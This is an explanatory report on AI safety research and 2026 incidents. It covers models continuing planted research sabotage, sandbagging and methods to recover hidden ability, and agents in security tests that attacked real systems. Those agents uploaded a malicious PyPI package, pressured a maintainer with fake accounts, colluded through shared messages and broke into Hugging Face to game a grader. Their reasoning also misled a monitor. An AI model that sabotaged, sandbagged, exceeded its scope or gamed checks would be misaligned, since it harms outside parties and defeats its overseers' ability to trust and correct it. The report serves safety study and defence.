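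Kirk and colleagues also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. They gave each model a record of a task that contained sabotage, presented it as the model's own earlier work, and let the model continue the task. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 Preview never did. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, so someone who read only the output could easily have been misled.

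Mythos Preview never started sabotage in the unprompted scenarios, so the 7% rate at which it continued existing sabotage is not the chance that it will sabotage a research project. The rate is more relevant when an agent takes over work that another agent may have compromised. It could also be too low, because a model that realises it didn't write the earlier steps has little reason to continue them.

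Evaluation awareness limits what both results show. When the researchers asked afterwards, every model classified all of the transcripts with planted sabotage as tests. Opus 4.7 Preview also mentioned being tested in 21.7% of the unprompted runs, without being asked. The models probably recognized the tests from the tasks, because the simulated workplace was hard to tell from real use. The zero result is good evidence that these models don't sabotage research indiscriminately, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't do so when confident that nobody was testing them.

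An agent's inclination to sabotage matters more because checking finished research is unreliable. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors barely beat chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. They had an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best models reached about 0.74.

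### Recovering an ability that a model hides

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, makes a test of its ability misleading. UK AISI studies sandbagging because it could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

Researchers usually study sandbagging in models they have trained to underperform, because they then know how well the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, and its score fell to 36.1% of normal. After safety training, the score rose to 95.6%.

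*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* proposes adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. More noise makes an honest model perform worse, but it can make a sandbagging model perform better, probably because it disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. The method recovered the full performance of Mistral Large 120B when the model underperformed without being told to. It requires access to the weights, so customers who rent a closed model can't use it.

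In a 2026 study, Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether people could train a model to stop sandbagging even if their best supervisor was weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the experiment as a contest between two teams. The red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers whenever its instructions called for them, which it did up to 90% of the time. The tasks were Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems.

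The blue team tried to recover the model's real ability with ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it, which made the test harder than many real cases would be.

The blue team used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the supervisor rewards those it judges to be good.

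| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1-8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | Almost none |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

Reinforcement learning failed on its own because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. When the blue team rewarded only answers that matched the ten verified ones, the model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Imitation training stopped the model from consistently answering wrongly, even when some of the imitated answers were wrong. The model then tried correct answers during reinforcement learning, and the rewards made them more frequent.

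The method worked much less well when Ryd and colleagues gave the sandbagging model clues about whether it was in training or real use. With Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. A model that can tell the difference can answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to sandbagging. In some runs, reinforcement learning reversed some of the gains from imitation.

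Developers need to make training look the same to the model as real use, including the instructions and prompt format. That may be difficult because recent models often suspect they are being tested.

The 83–99% figure from ten verified answers is encouraging for anyone who already has a few confirmed results. But each task took one short step, while an agent examining a large program makes hundreds of decisions and could underperform in any of them. The sandbagging was also artificial, and may have been easier to remove than a habit a model had developed on its own. Nobody knows a real model's full performance, so if training raises a scanner's recall from 50% to 60%, the developer can't tell whether it removed some sandbagging or taught the model something new.

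### Security tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during security tests. All three had switched off or reduced the safeguards that normally limit hacking, because they wanted to measure what the models could do.

| Tester | Internet access during the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open by mistake, though the agents were told they had none | Four Claude models gained access to outside systems, in seven runs |
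| UK AISI | Switched on deliberately | Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |

Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a secret called the flag. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

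Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs. When Anthropic replayed the runs with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

At UK AISI, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Maintainers now have to consider that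 an AI-written contribution may be an attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident, which involved many agents, to an internal research model. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and passed on ways to reach the internet. Several then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests.

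### How the agents discounted evidence

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. To test whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the PyPI run, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had recognised such signs about 1% of the time. It had called the results part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question.

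Some of this gap may exist because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. But when the original did take a position, it was almost always wrong.

An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica. It took 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy of the model took 66% that way. The model had gathered useful evidence but misread it, so telling an agent to check its assumptions may not be enough if the same agent interprets the results.

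These comparisons support using reviewers without prior context, as in Agarwal's pipeline. An agent that has spent hours pursuing a suspected vulnerability may read new evidence in its favour, much as Mythos 5 did. Giving the raw evidence to a fresh copy of the agent takes few resources, although the copy will still share any blind spots from training.

Mythos 5's answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence for it had, if anything, become stronger.

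In one set of replays, Anthropic added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

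Reminders worked but wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction given once at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the end.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions when they replayed the UK AISI incident without internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once about four had been added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. It still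 attacked in every replay with all 16 added.

After a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions rather than in a summary, and a model might obey it more reliably there.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked when they had said that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, asking an agent about its conduct is evidently a poor way to predict it, and asking an agent whether its own report is honest is probably unreliable too.

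Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that the test was about its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

### Mistake or deception?

In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September the company withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own account. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

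Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 had information that it left out of its writing. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 19% of the actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions can be made up, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading or tried to hide what it had done.

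Biased reasoning falls between honest error and deliberate deception, and in one respect it is harder to deal with than either. A reviewer looking for lies may find none, because the model's reasoning is sincere, or at least consistent, in supporting the wrong conclusion. Reviewers who expect ordinary mistakes to point in different directions may also miss the bias, since these mistakes all favoured finishing the task.

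The OpenAI incident fits reward hacking better. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flags by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had used the intended vulnerability, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's own version of the grader had no such check, so the attacks couldn't have raised the agents' scores. The grader would also have accepted the flags obtained by cheating, so anyone who relied on the scores alone would have overestimated how well the agents could exploit software.

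### What the incidents show about test environments

UK AISI now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That lesson applies to all three organisations. At Anthropic, the instructions caused a further problem by falsely telling the models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat the real internet as fake. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

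Impossible tasks made matters worse, because agents that had run out of legitimate ideas kept going and took greater risks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it elsewhere.

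Giving an agent a way to stop can help. Anthropic replayed that incident with an added instruction that the model could end the task, without penalty, if a fault had made it impossible. When the replay began at the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it began later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The same option might improve vulnerability reports, since an agent that can only succeed by reporting something has a reason to report a flaw that isn't there.

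These problems also affect how much a safety test can establish. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious, because none of them combined signs that the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a test the company has since built to combine the two, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results are therefore good evidence that the models differ, but they don't establish how often any of them would attack a real system.

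Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders access to investigate. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the alignment problems in the OpenAI incident. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to examine Anthropic's four incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Outside investigation is a stronger check than a company's own account, particularly because Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify the evidence and could not verify all the classifications by hand.

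### Text that misleads an agent or its monitor

Text that an agent reads can also make it misbehave. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to use planted text to make other AI coding assistants act against their users' wishes, so hostile text in a project may come from another agent. At OpenAI, agents sometimes adopted goals from messages that other agents had left. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted an order to proceed, with a six-minute deadline.

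Training can make models more resistant to hostile text, but the protection may be narrow. In Anthropic's August trial, a method developed against one prompt-injection benchmark barely helped on another. A team can measure the effect of hostile text on its own scanner by planting the same known flaws in two copies of a program and adding misleading text to one. If the agent finds 75% of the flaws without the text and 60% with it, the text has hidden a fifth of the flaws the agent would otherwise have found. Counting how often the agent mentions the text would not give this figure, because an agent can notice a suspicious comment and still be influenced by it.

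Some defences work even if the agent doesn't notice that it is being manipulated. If an agent reads untrusted code without access to passwords or the internet, a successful manipulation can spoil its report but can't reach other systems. Running a reproducer outside the agent's workspace will catch many invented flaws that misleading text in the code led the agent to report. It won't reveal a real flaw that the text led the agent to ignore, but a second scan with the comments removed may do so if the misleading text is in the comments.

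An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads agents' reasoning after a run, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents but missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

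These tests came after the incidents, when the developers knew what to look for. OpenAI likewise used findings from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the same kinds of behaviour. Recall could be much lower for a new kind of misbehaviour. A monitor that sees an agent's actions without its explanations would be harder to mislead, but it would also miss any intention that appears only in the reasoning.
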